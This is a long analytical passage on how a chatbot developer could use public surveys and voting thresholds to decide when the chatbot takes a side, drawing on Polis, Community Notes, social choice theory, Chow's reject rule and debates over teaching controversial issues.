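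Blair and colleagues tested the measures on ballots from two French presidential elections. The ballots let voters approve of any number of candidates. In the 2007 data, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean (with p set to −∞) both ranked him first. The Polis score ranked him 11th and put Arlette Laguiller first, although her support was more concentrated. Blair and colleagues attribute Bayrou's low rank to the particular groups that the clustering produced. The measures were closer on the 2002 data. The Polis score and the p-mean both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval but a less varied set of approvers.

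The researchers then deleted some of the French votes and checked how far each ranking moved. The rankings from the new measures stayed close to the originals, but the Polis ranking became noticeably worse once fewer than half of the votes remained. When the researchers kept only a small share of the votes and deleted the rest in the pattern that Polis's own method of choosing statements would produce, the Polis ranking correlated negatively with the one from the full data. Real Polis conversations have a similarly small share of votes. In the median dataset in the researchers' collection, participants had cast only 15.5% of the possible votes.

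Three scores gave different top statements for a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, which had 339 participants and 54 statements. The Polis score ranked first a warning that customers will have to pay more and may start spending less. The p-mean favored a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage, and pairwise disagreement favored one calling the policy a good but imperfect start on income inequality. A developer who took the top statement as common ground would get an argument against the policy from the Polis score and arguments for it from the other two.

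The new measures still depend on what participants write. If ten people submit nearly identical statements about parking fees, the average counts the same conflict ten times. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to remove irrelevant statements and suggest giving less weight to platitudes.

### Community Notes

Polis and Remesh mostly use their scores to rank statements, while Community Notes uses a cut-off. X launched the program as Birdwatch in January 2021 (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, 2026). Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note becomes public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

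Community Notes has no fixed groups. An explainer titled *Community Notes by X* describes how the algorithm works. A rating of "not helpful" counts as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. The algorithm then fits a model in which the predicted rating that user u gives note n is

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, and i_u is higher for users who rate most notes favorably. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. i_n is the approval the note gets regardless of viewpoint. A note appears when i_n reaches 0.4 and can disappear if i_n drops below 0.39.

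For example, suppose there are 100 raters, 80 at +1 on the viewpoint scale and 20 at −1, with μ = 0.2 and every i_u = 0. One note has i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. Its predicted rating is 1 from the 80 raters and 0 from the other 20, an average of 0.8. A second note has i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, so everyone's predicted rating is 0.7. The first note has the higher average, but only the second appears, because the cut-off of 0.4 applies to i_n and not to the share of raters who approve.

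This version of the model has a single scale of viewpoints, so part of the criticism by Blair and colleagues applies to it too. A note that people on the left and right both rate helpful could pass even if city dwellers and farmers disagree about it, as long as that disagreement doesn't follow the model's scale.

Meta's *Community Notes* publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Raters judge whether the note is helpful, not whether they agree with it or with the post, so their ratings are closer to what earlier sections called conduct opinion. A chatbot developer could similarly ask people to rate draft answers, and let the chatbot take a side only where a one-sided answer gets good ratings from people who disagree about the issue.

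X already applies its threshold to text written by AI. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examines data from September 2025 to March 2026, when automated accounts could submit notes alongside volunteers. X had enrolled 27 such accounts, and human raters judged their notes by the same process as volunteers' notes. But each judgment is about one specific text, while a chatbot would have to apply a survey result to thousands of differently worded questions.

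### Choosing the groups

Closure fails when the developer compares car owners with everyone else. But suppose 500 residents are under 45 and 500 are older, and 375 in each age group support closure. The minimum across age groups is then 0.75, so closure passes a two-thirds threshold on the same votes. A developer that wanted its chatbot to recommend closure could report the age groups and leave out car ownership. That would let it change the outcome after seeing the votes, which a fixed share was supposed to prevent.

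Publishing the list of groups before the survey prevents this, though the company still draws up the list. The company could ask the public which divisions matter, but it would need a voting rule for that question too.

Polis partly takes the choice of groups away from the company by deriving them from the votes, but the grouping method and the statements still affect which groups appear. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect groups, and that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns. The advantage of k-means is that its results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret. The organizers of a Polis conversation can also write the first statements and decide which later ones to accept. If no statement touches on driving or parking, car owners may never show up as a group.

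*Bridging Systems* (2023), which sets out open problems for this field, argues more generally that people can contest any formula for bridging because the underlying idea is imprecise. Some of a developer's choices are still better than others, for reasons that votes alone don't supply. In the car example, car owners have a strong claim to count as a group because the policy restricts what they do, while residents whose surnames begin with M have no claim.

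### Whether only bland statements pass

Requiring agreement in every group might select statements too vague to offend anyone. Car owners and cyclists can probably both support "a center that works for everyone," because each group can read it as support for its own view.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements have this advantage. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it permits. For each statement and each concrete case, such as a delivery van entering the center at noon, raters judge whether the statement allows it. The score is 0 if the raters agree on every case and 1 if they divide evenly on every case. To do this at scale, the researchers had one language model write the cases and another act as raters with different backgrounds.

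Researchers expected ambiguous statements to get more agreement across groups. They studied four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Polis had sorted the participants in each conversation into two main groups, and the researchers measured bridging by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates. More ambiguous statements did not score higher on this measure in any of the four conversations.

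A second dataset came from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for small groups of people who disagree. As the drafts became more ambiguous, fewer participants strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed changed little.

This is moderate evidence against the objection. The simulated ambiguity scores correlated at 0.48 with human raters' scores in a single test on 20 university speech policies, and the researchers didn't check them against human raters for the Polis statements. The comparison is also observational, so other differences between the statements could have hidden an effect.

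A statement can also be clear but bland. "The city should repair broken traffic lights" would pass in every group because nobody objects to it. The Seattle statement ranked first by pairwise disagreement, with 72% approval, begins by saying that something needs to be done about income inequality, which people who disagree about the wage itself can easily accept. A score can reward statements that avoid the dispute, even though bridging, according to *Bridging Systems*, doesn't mean moving everyone to a uniform center.

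How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the score. If a user asks whether the city should close its center, the threshold applies to that question, and the chatbot can't meet it by answering an easier one. If the developer instead picks the highest-scoring statements from a large pool as the chatbot's rules, statements that are easy to agree on will take the place of those that would resolve a conflict.

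### The veto of a small group

With a two-thirds minimum in each group, 67 of the 200 car owners, or 6.7% of the city, can stop the chatbot from recommending closure. Under the 80% threshold for the whole public, blocking an answer took 201 residents. If the developer also counts the 50 taxi drivers as a group, 17 of them can block the recommendation. But 67 opponents who don't belong to any recognized group have no veto.

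Polis's designers created the score to provide this protection. It is easiest to defend when the group has something particular at stake, as the car owners do. But the same rule also protects a group united by a mistaken belief or by a good organizer. Schwartzberg's objection, discussed earlier, that powerful groups can use a veto as easily as vulnerable ones is stronger here because the group can be so small.

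Columbia Journalism Review describes a case on X that shows how an organized group might exploit such a rule. The account Shadow of Ezra had posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that had no credible evidence, and a note refuting it reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The account's owner then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about 24 hours the note lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was the cause, but the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another made similar requests. The model corrects for raters' viewpoints and then gives all raters equal influence, so it offers little protection against people who rate dishonestly.

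When a veto succeeds, the chatbot still presents the majority's view alongside the other, so the majority loses little on a question like car-free streets. The harm is greater when the vetoing group is wrong about a fact, because a balanced answer then gives a false claim undeserved weight.

A developer could ignore groups below some minimum size, such as 10% of the public. But among 1,000 residents, a group of 101 would then have a veto and a group of 99 would not, which gives organizers a strong reason to recruit two more people.

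### Blocking power in proportion to size

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule without such a jump. It builds on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Each person ranks a pool of possible answers. A coalition with a share t of the public can block an answer if all its members prefer the same set of other answers, and that set makes up more than 1 − t of the pool. The answers that no coalition can block form the core.

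To block an answer, all members of a coalition of 30% therefore have to prefer more than 70% of the pool to it. A smaller coalition has to prefer a larger share of the pool, so it can block only the answers its members like least. With ten equally common answers, the alternatives to any one answer make up 90% of the pool, so a coalition needs more than 100 of the 1,000 residents to block anything. The 67 car owners couldn't block an answer on their own. This threshold resembles the 1/k cut-off that Stray and colleagues discuss.

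The rule also avoids having to choose groups, because it applies to every possible coalition, including ones that survey designers wouldn't think to list. A resident can belong to many of them. Chooi and colleagues developed it partly as an alternative to the voting method in the Habermas Machine, which lets a narrow majority override a minority. In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, they found that standard voting rules could pick statements far outside the core. Language models that wrote their own compromise statements usually did well, but did much worse when the researchers hadn't tuned them to the population.

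Suppose the pool for the chatbot's decision has three equally common answers: yes, no and a balanced answer. Residents rank their own side's answer first, the balanced answer second and the opposing answer last, which is the order of the average ratings in the study by Stray and colleagues. Opponents of closure all prefer "no" and the balanced answer, two thirds of the pool, to "yes," so the rule lets them block "yes" if they make up more than a third of the city. Supporters prefer only "yes," a third of the pool, to the balanced answer, so they can block the balanced answer if they make up more than two thirds.

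Under these assumptions, the proportional veto core is a two-thirds rule for the whole public. In the city where car owners object, 75% support is enough, so the chatbot recommends closure. Being a group gives the car owners no extra protection. Whether that is a flaw depends on why a developer wanted cross-group agreement. The rule prevents a small group from controlling the answer, but it lets a large majority outvote the people the decision would burden.

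The two-thirds figure comes from the mix of answers in the pool. By the same calculation, the share needed for "yes" is 1 minus the proportion of "yes" answers. If that proportion is 10%, closure needs more than 90% support, but at 40% it needs just over 60%. A pool with 40% "yes" and 10% "no" would make it much easier for the chatbot to recommend closure than to oppose it.

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the pool needs to be broadly acceptable to the voters. One suggestion is to use a base model, a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant, because such models appear more politically moderate. Another is to have a model write each answer from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter. If all those voters would give a plain yes or no, the share of "yes" answers in the pool matches the share of "yes" supporters in the city, and the rule becomes simple majority.

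## Thresholds that vary with the topic and the stakes

An overly long chatbot answer wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but bad advice about a dying parent may cause a family irreversible loss. A single threshold would require the same majority in both cases. The alternative is to require a larger majority where a one-sided answer could do more damage.

The idea that the threshold should depend on the question is at least as old as Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *Voting*, he gives two rules for choosing the size of a majority. The vote should be closer to unanimous for more important questions, and the margin can be smaller for more urgent ones, down to a single vote when a decision can't wait. Rousseau wanted to combine the two rules but didn't explain how to weigh them against each other.

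### Buchanan and Tullock's optimal majority

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose a voting rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which rule a person would want for a group before knowing which side they will be on in later votes. The person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are what they lose when the group decides against them. These fall as the required share of votes rises, and reach zero at unanimity, where everyone has a veto. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of getting people to agree. These rise with the required share, and rise steeply near unanimity because each holdout can demand a lot in return for consent. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs.

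The totals below use invented numbers for two kinds of decision in the same city.

| Required share | Street repairs: external + decision-making costs | Taking private homes: external + decision-making costs |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 30 + 5 = 35 | 400 + 5 = 405 |
| 70% | 15 + 12 = 27 | 300 + 12 = 312 |
| 95% | 2 + 60 = 62 | 40 + 60 = 100 |

Of these three rules, a resident would choose 70% for street repairs and 95% for taking homes. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different activities. They also see nothing special about one half as a threshold, remarking that 51% hardly seems better than 49%.

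*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that their method can yield several optimal majorities, and that the lowest total may lie at an extreme, where the best choice is unanimity or no collective decision at all.

Applying the method to a chatbot also raises a problem. People who answer a survey don't bargain, so a higher threshold doesn't make the survey harder to run. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if decisions took almost no time or effort to make, a rational person would always choose unanimity. But a chatbot that waited for unanimity would give a balanced answer to almost every question. The drawback of raising its threshold is that it gives more of these answers.

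### Chow's rule

Engineers face a similar tradeoff when they build a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and allow it to decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a modern version. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and c for declining, where the designer sets c in advance. If the classifier's best guess has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer only if 1 − p is less than c, which means p must exceed 1 − c. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the best guess must have more than an 80% chance of being right.

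In that version, the penalty for declining is the same for every input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the penalty, and therefore the cut-off, varies by input. A chatbot with a different threshold for each topic would work the same way.

Chow's p is the probability that an answer is correct, but an opinion split only measures how many people hold a view. We can connect the two by counting an answer as an error when the user disagrees with it. If 80% of the public supports closing the city center to cars, and the chatbot knows nothing about the user, there is an 80% chance that the user supports closure. Chow's rule then applies directly to the split, but it reduces the number of answers that users disagree with, which may not be the same as reducing the number of false answers.

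### An illustrative cost model

This model is only an illustration. Let s be the share of users who hold the majority view, and assume for now that nobody passes. If the chatbot takes the majority's side, each dissenter loses L. If it presents alternatives, every user loses h, because they have to read more and still make up their own mind.

Taking a side costs (1 − s)L per user on average, and presenting alternatives costs h. Taking a side is cheaper when

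(1 − s)L < h, or s > 1 − h/L.

This is Chow's rule with h/L in place of c. The threshold is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, if L is 2.5 times h, and 1 − 1/10, or 90%, if L is ten times h. In a city of 1,000 residents with L = 10 and h = 1, a 900 to 100 split is the break-even point, because the total loss is 1,000 whether 100 dissenters lose 10 each or all 1,000 residents lose 1 each from a balanced answer.

| L/h | Threshold |
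|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

A developer who uses an 80% threshold for every topic is in effect assuming that L is always five times h. The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected give a break-even majority of about 78%, which is close to 80%. But participants were rating text on a screen, and the ratings don't measure what a person loses by acting on bad advice.

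If 75% of the public is on one side, the developer only needs to know whether L is more than four times h, not the exact value of L/h.

If people who pass lose nothing from a one-sided answer, then under the model the chatbot should take a side when the share of people who disagree is below h/L. In the earlier example, 60% agree, 10% disagree and 30% pass. If a developer set L at eight times h, the threshold would be 12.5%, so the chatbot could take a side. But people who haven't made up their minds may benefit most from seeing the alternatives. If they lose as much as dissenters do, a one-sided answer hurts 40% of users, and the chatbot should stay balanced.

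### Three applications

**Answer length.** Suppose most users prefer short answers. The chatbot can ask each user which length they want instead of presenting arguments for both. The question takes each user about four seconds. If the chatbot gives short answers without asking, a user who wants more detail needs about ten seconds to request it. L/h is then 2.5, so 60% support is enough. If the request took less than eight seconds, the threshold would fall below one half, and the chatbot could follow the larger side. The same reasoning applies to the choice between a formal and a casual tone.

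**End-of-life advice.** A woman asks whether her father, who has advanced dementia and can no longer eat, should have a feeding tube. Suppose 85% of the public would decline the tube. If the family shares the values of the other 15%, a recommendation to decline could lead to a death they regret for years. A developer who sets L at 50 times h gets a threshold of 98%, so the chatbot presents alternatives.

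High stakes alone don't produce this result, because multiplying both harms by 100 leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold depends on how much worse a wrong recommendation is than a balanced answer. If the doctors need a decision within the hour, a balanced answer harms the woman more than it would if she were planning months ahead. If h is five times as high and L is the same, the threshold falls from 98% to 90%. Rousseau's two rules therefore correspond to the two harms in the model, with L rising with importance and h with urgency.

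The two possible recommendations also carry different risks. Declining the tube can lead to an irreversible death, while doctors can usually remove a tube later. A developer might therefore set L at 50 times h for a recommendation to decline the tube and at ten times h for a recommendation to accept it, which gives thresholds of 98% and 90%. This rule violates May's neutrality condition because the two sides need different shares, but the developer has a reason for the difference. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also proposes a separate cut-off for each category, because Chow's single cut-off no longer gives the best tradeoff when a classifier's probability estimates contain errors.

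**A restriction on adult users.** Suppose a survey asks whether the chatbot should refuse to write erotic fiction, even for adults. Without a ban, each adult could choose. Adults who want the fiction would lose it completely under a ban, while supporters of the ban can avoid it by not asking for it, so h is probably small. If L is 20 times h, a ban would need more than 95% support.

A ban on helping users write threats to their neighbors looks different, because the threats harm the neighbors, who may not use the chatbot. We can add a term e for the harm to other people, averaged over all users, when the chatbot leaves the choice to each user. The threshold becomes 1 − (h + e)/L. With L = 20 and h = 1, it is 95% if e is 0 and 50% if e is 9. If e is 19 or more, the threshold is zero or below, so the harm justifies the restriction regardless of the vote.

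### What the formula cannot supply

A developer can measure how long people take to read a balanced answer, but setting the ratio L/h also requires judging how many minutes of other people's reading would make up for one family's regret, which can't be measured. The values of 50 and 20 above are guesses that a reasonable person could double or halve.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a loss. A dissenter may dislike a one-sided answer that is well supported and useful to them. If the developer counts the dislike, L goes up and the chatbot gives more balanced answers. If the developer counts only the consequences of acting on the answer, L may be close to zero. The developer must also decide whether to count harm to people who don't use the chatbot, which e includes.

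L is an average, which can hide large differences between dissenters. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents oppose closing the city center to cars. If each would lose 2 and h is 1, the threshold is 50%. But if ten of the 100 are disabled drivers who would lose 100 each, the average loss is 11.8 and the threshold is over 91%. An agree/disagree survey wouldn't detect this difference in losses. Requiring agreement in every group might, if disabled drivers count as a group.

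The model also assumes that many small gains can outweigh one person's loss. Suppose L = 50, h = 1 and 99% of 1,000 users agree on a topic. If the chatbot takes the majority's side, ten users lose 50 each, or 500 in total, while a balanced answer would produce a total loss of 1,000. The formula therefore favors a serious loss for ten people over a small inconvenience for the others. Someone who finds that unacceptable objects to adding up losses at all, and a higher L would only raise the level of agreement at which the same thing happens.

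### Defaults and restrictions

The majority required to act on a preference can vary widely depending on whether users can override the resulting rule. Suppose 85% of the public wants the chatbot not to write erotic fiction. If the developer makes this a default that adults can switch off, a dissenter loses only the time it takes to change a setting. With L at three times h, the threshold is 67%, so 85% support is enough for the default, but it would not be enough for a ban with a threshold of 95%.

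Buchanan and Tullock similarly would require something close to unanimity for collective decisions that restrict human or property rights the community has already accepted. For example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot of land may need near-consensus among the owners of nearby property. Without that protection, they argue, a person may rationally prefer to leave the matter to private choice, even if other people's choices do them some harm. For a chatbot, private choice means letting each adult user decide. OpenAI drew a related distinction in responding to public input, as it was more reluctant to change its higher-level rules than its defaults.

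A low threshold is appropriate for a default only if users know about the setting and can find it. If the developer puts it in a menu that few people open, most dissenters lose about as much as they would under a ban.

The argument for a higher share also depends on which option counts as the restriction. If the chatbot already refuses to write erotic fiction, supporters of the refusal could say that allowing it is the change, and that the change needs 95%. The refusal would then survive with 6% support. To prevent this, the developer has to specify that users choose for themselves whenever a restriction falls short of the threshold, whatever the current rule is. That seems right for requests that mainly affect the person making them, but it is a poor rule for requests that endanger others, because a high threshold for restrictions would protect the user rather than the victim.

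### Basic rights

Suppose 99.95% of the public wants the chatbot to refuse to help members of a small religion. If L is 1,000 times h, the threshold is 99.9% and the proposal passes. The developer could keep raising L, but for any finite L, some majority short of unanimity is large enough to pass the proposal. Requiring unanimity would block it as long as one member of the religion took part in the survey, but would also let anyone who answered carelessly block any other proposal.

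The simpler solution is to keep some questions out of the vote. Even Rousseau, who thought a majority's vote binds everyone else once a society exists, held that nobody can make another person subject without consent, and denied that the child of a slave is born a slave. A short list of exclusions might cover an AI's duty to serve people equally regardless of religion or race, and its duty not to help with violence. The list would be based on rights and reasons, which a vote can't replace.

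People who agree that rights exist often disagree about what those rights cover. One person may see a ban on insulting a religion as protection for believers, and another as a violation of free speech. If the developer puts every such dispute on the list, it can remove most of the public's influence by calling its own preferences rights. I would limit the list to cases where the proposal denies an identifiable group something that everyone else gets. For disputes where two rights conflict, I would use a high threshold or a balanced answer.

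### Letting the public set the thresholds

If the costs are value judgments, the public could help to make them. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Before development starts, the people it affects agree on measures and minimum values the finished system must meet. For a system that filters job applications, they might consent only if tests show its bias is below a certain level. Because companies often repurpose AI systems, each new use would need its own authorization.

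The method for choosing these thresholds also applies to a chatbot's threshold, although these are levels of performance and a chatbot's is a share of votes. Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, to limit the influence of outliers and strategic voters. Suppose five residents propose 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% as the share required for end-of-life questions. The median is 90% and the mean is 85%. If the first resident exaggerates and proposes 0%, the mean falls to 73%, but the median stays at 90%.

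The median offers less protection against a coordinated majority. If three of the five residents expect to be on the winning side of end-of-life questions, they can all say 51%, and the median becomes 51%.

### Who classifies the topics

The main objection to variable thresholds is that whoever classifies the topics can decide the outcomes. Suppose 75% of residents support closing the city center to cars. If the developer files the question under traffic planning, with a threshold of 60%, the chatbot recommends closure. If the developer files it under access for disabled people, with a threshold of 90%, the chatbot presents alternatives. Both labels are accurate, so the developer could get the answer it wants on any question that fits both categories and has support between 60% and 90%, without changing any votes or published thresholds.

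The developer can reduce this freedom by publishing the categories and their thresholds before the survey, along with a rule for questions that fit more than one category. If the rule is to use the highest applicable threshold, the question needs 90% agreement to count as settled. The drawback of this rule is that almost any policy affects some sensitive interest, so a campaigner who finds one can push the question into a stricter category.

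Publishing the categories in advance doesn't help much if the developer already knows the likely result from earlier polls. A company that expects 75% support for a tax on data centers can put taxation in the category that requires 80% before it runs its own poll. This would be harder if outsiders classified the questions without seeing the poll results, though they may also know about the earlier polls. The developer could also ask two teams to classify the same questions independently and publish how often they disagree. If the teams often disagree on questions where the category determines whether the result counts as settled, the categories are too vague to use.

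### Whether voting on the rules leads to a regress

The public could classify the topics by vote, but that vote also needs a threshold, and a vote on that threshold needs another, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock recognize this regress and set it aside by assuming that people choose the basic rules unanimously. They think people can agree on rules more easily than on particular decisions because they don't know which side they will be on later. But they concede that their analysis has little relevance where a society is sharply divided into lasting groups and one has a clear advantage. On end-of-life questions, many religious people know in advance which side they will be on.

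Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if a society that uses it would not vote to replace it. Some societies have no such rule. In one example, five voters must decide how many votes a change should require. Three of them prefer two votes, one prefers three and one prefers four. If the rule is two votes, the voters who prefer three and four can raise it to three. If it is three, the other three voters can lower it to two. If it is four, everyone except the voter who prefers four wants to lower it, and four votes are enough. All five would abandon a rule of one vote or five.

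The example depends on a rule that lets fewer than half the voters win. Barberà and Jackson prove that if a society rules out thresholds below half, at least one self-stable rule always exists. A developer also has good reason to rule them out, because two opposing answers could both meet a 40% threshold.

They also prove that a separate rule for changing the rules can always stop the regress. Simple majority for ordinary decisions is self-stable in every society if changing it requires unanimity. So is the ordinary rule that the median voter prefers, if changing it requires at least a simple majority. The amendment rule also applies to changes to itself, so nobody has to add further levels. However, the common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments doesn't always last. In one example, 11 of 16 voters, just over two thirds, would lower the ordinary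 requirement below one half.

California's two-thirds requirement for local school bonds was unstable because a statewide ballot measure could change it by simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have met either the old requirement or the new one.

A chatbot's rules could fail in the same way. If end-of-life advice requires 98% but a simple majority can move a question into a category with a lower threshold, 60% of the public can reclassify the question and then win the vote on it. The developer could require 98% for reclassification too, but then the first classification would be almost impossible to correct. A less rigid option is to let a simple majority reclassify a question but apply the change only to surveys held at least a year later. This delay would work best where opinion shifts during the year,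 and would offer little protection where people rarely change their minds.

A self-stable rule can still be unfair. Barberà and Jackson say they are trying to identify constitutions that can last, not better ones, and a bad rule can last a long time if changing it requires unanimity. Their model also takes the list of voters as given. For a chatbot, the developer chooses whom to survey and writes the initial rule for amendments, and no earlier vote has authorized either choice.

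## The view that no vote share settles a question

Some people think vote shares shouldn't settle any question, even outside a short list of basic rights. In their view, a developer can learn what residents want from 90% support for closing the city center to cars, but whether the chatbot may recommend closure depends on how good the arguments are.

The argument has three premises:

1. A chatbot should present alternatives when reasonable positions conflict, and may take a side when only one position is reasonable.
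2. Whether a position is reasonable depends on the evidence and arguments for it.
3. The number of people who hold a position doesn't show how good its evidence and arguments are.

It follows that vote shares can't determine whether a question is settled or open. A 50/50 public split on whether vaccines cause autism would be no reason for a two-sided answer, because the evidence is all on one side. If the public split 95/5 on feeding tubes for dying patients, the chatbot should still present alternatives as long as the 5% have a reasonable case.

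The third premise is too strong as stated. Under the jury theorem, votes are evidence when voters are independent and right more often than wrong. A defender of the view can accept this and answer that a vote is only one piece of evidence, and a weak one where better evidence exists. A large vaccine trial outweighs a survey of people who haven't read it. Votes can also reflect something that matters in itself. If 900 of the 1,000 residents would enjoy a car-free center, their enjoyment is a reason to close the center to cars. But the strength of that reason depends on what each resident gains or loses, so no particular vote share settles the question.

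Someone could also reject the first premise and say that a chatbot presents alternative views out of respect for the people who hold them, whether or not the views are reasonable. Much of the case for counting votes starts from this idea.

### Controversial issues in the classroom

Teachers face nearly the same choice as chatbot developers, and philosophers of education have argued about it for decades. They call teaching directive when the teacher tries to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and nondirective when the teacher tries to help them understand the claim without pushing them either way.

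One proposal, the behavioral criterion, is that an issue is controversial if people in fact disagree about it. This requires a threshold for how many people must disagree. If a handful is enough, then whether the Holocaust happened is controversial, because a few people deny it. If the threshold is higher, a false belief still becomes controversial once enough people hold it.

Robert Dearden proposed an alternative, the epistemic criterion, in 1981, and Michael Hand defended it in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). As Warnick and Smith put it in *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), a matter is controversial under this criterion when people can hold contrary views on it without those views being "contrary to reason." Whether a question is controversial therefore depends on the quality of the arguments for each view, not on how many people hold it.

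Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds two arguments for the criterion in Hand's work. In the first, Hand writes that if teachers stay neutral wherever people disagree, the implication is that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief." Warnick and Smith reply that a math teacher can set a problem and withhold the answer without students concluding that there isn't one, since they understand that they are supposed to work it out.

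Tillson accepts that reply, but it works less well for a chatbot. A person who asks whether vaccines cause autism has not agreed to take part in an exercise. If the answer gives each side a paragraph, they may well conclude that the evidence is balanced.

Hand's second argument is that a teacher without decisive evidence can persuade students only by non-rational means, which is indoctrination. Tillson disagrees, because evidence can be good enough to make a belief rational without being so good that denying the belief is irrational, and a teacher can present such evidence honestly. One of his examples is the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. He still opposes teaching this theory as fact, because students would become as sure of it as they are that dinosaurs existed.

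He makes the same complaint about Warnick and Smith's compromise, "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses a position, gives the reasons and asks students to think about why it might be wrong. In his view, a teacher who handles every topic this way gives students too little help in telling what is certain from what is merely plausible. A chatbot that took sides this way would also need to say each time how strong the evidence is.

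Tillson defends the epistemic criterion only for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed is harmful. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, and a heavy smoker with lung cancer asked why nobody had told him, "You never asked" would be a terrible answer. Tillson holds that teachers have a duty to teach the truth as the truth when the evidence is decisive and the stakes are high. In the previous section's cost model, high stakes raised the threshold for end-of-life advice because the wrong recommendation did the most damage. With smoking, a balanced answer does the most damage, so high stakes are a reason to take a side.

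A nondirective style can also be directive in practice. Tillson gives the example of a teacher who says "that's right" to one student and raises an eyebrow at another. A chatbot can do the same in an answer that gives both sides equal space, by writing that supporters of closure "point out" something while opponents "claim" something.

### Counting experts

A teacher or a developer still has to find out which positions are reasonable. Tillson doesn't expect teachers to assess the evidence in every field, so he tells them to rely on agreement among the relevant experts. He compares this to checking a difficult sum, where you become more confident each time someone else independently gets the same result. Under this rule, a correct idea may have to wait. Tillson suggests that Darwin's theory already counted as knowledge while experts were still divided over it, but he would have teachers present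 a theory as knowledge only after the experts have accepted it.

This again means counting people, now experts, and Tillson doesn't say what share of them must agree. A developer who followed him would have to decide whether 80% of climate scientists is enough or whether it takes 97%. Still, counting experts is much easier to defend than counting residents, because experts have seen evidence that most residents haven't and have the training to judge it. Tillson notes that the world's population has failed to converge on the best-supported views about evolution, global warming and vaccines.

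The question of a car-free center has no comparable group to count. Traffic engineers can predict journey times and air quality, but they have no special authority on how much quiet streets are worth. A chatbot that waited for expert agreement on questions like this would almost always present alternatives.

Tillson reports that some philosophers therefore use two standards. They rely on science for questions that science can answer, and on the community's agreement for moral and political ones, such as whether slavery is wrong or women deserve the vote. This would restore a role for public opinion on questions where experts can't help. Hand rejects the division and applies one standard to both kinds of question, a position he still defended in *Revisited* (2025), an essay on objections made since 2008. If he is right, "slavery is wrong" is settled because the arguments for it are decisive,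 and it was settled before most people agreed.

### Questions that move between open and settled

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied how 21 high school teachers handled political discussion, use both evidence and agreement to judge whether a question is settled. In an interview with Kappan, an education magazine, Hess defines a settled issue as one with "broad-based agreement that a particular decision is well-warranted." She considers the empirical question of whether humans are changing the climate settled, but the policy question of what to do about it open. For policy questions, Hess and McAvoy look at whether the dispute is active in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms.

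On this account, women's suffrage was an open question in 1900 and is settled now, so a chatbot in 1900 would have presented alternatives. On Hand's account, the answer was correct all along and people came to recognize it. A chatbot following Hand's account in 1900 would have supported suffrage if its developer had judged the arguments correctly.

Settled questions can also reopen. Hess said in the same interview, published in the winter of 2017–18, that Americans were debating many questions that she and others had thought settled. This is a weakness in a rule for chatbots, because a political party could reopen a question by adding it to its platform, without offering a new argument, and the chatbot would have to present alternatives again.

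A teacher who takes a side may also influence students less than it seems. Hess reports that parents and teachers often expect students to adopt a teacher's views, but that she and McAvoy found no evidence of this among 17- and 18-year-olds. However, those students were hearing other views in a planned discussion, unlike a person alone with a chatbot.

### Mill's lone dissenter

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument against settling questions by majority opinion. He wrote that if everyone but one person held the same opinion, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. The dissenter may be right, or partly right. Even if the dissenter is completely wrong, people who never hear an objection forget why they hold the correct view and repeat it as dogma.

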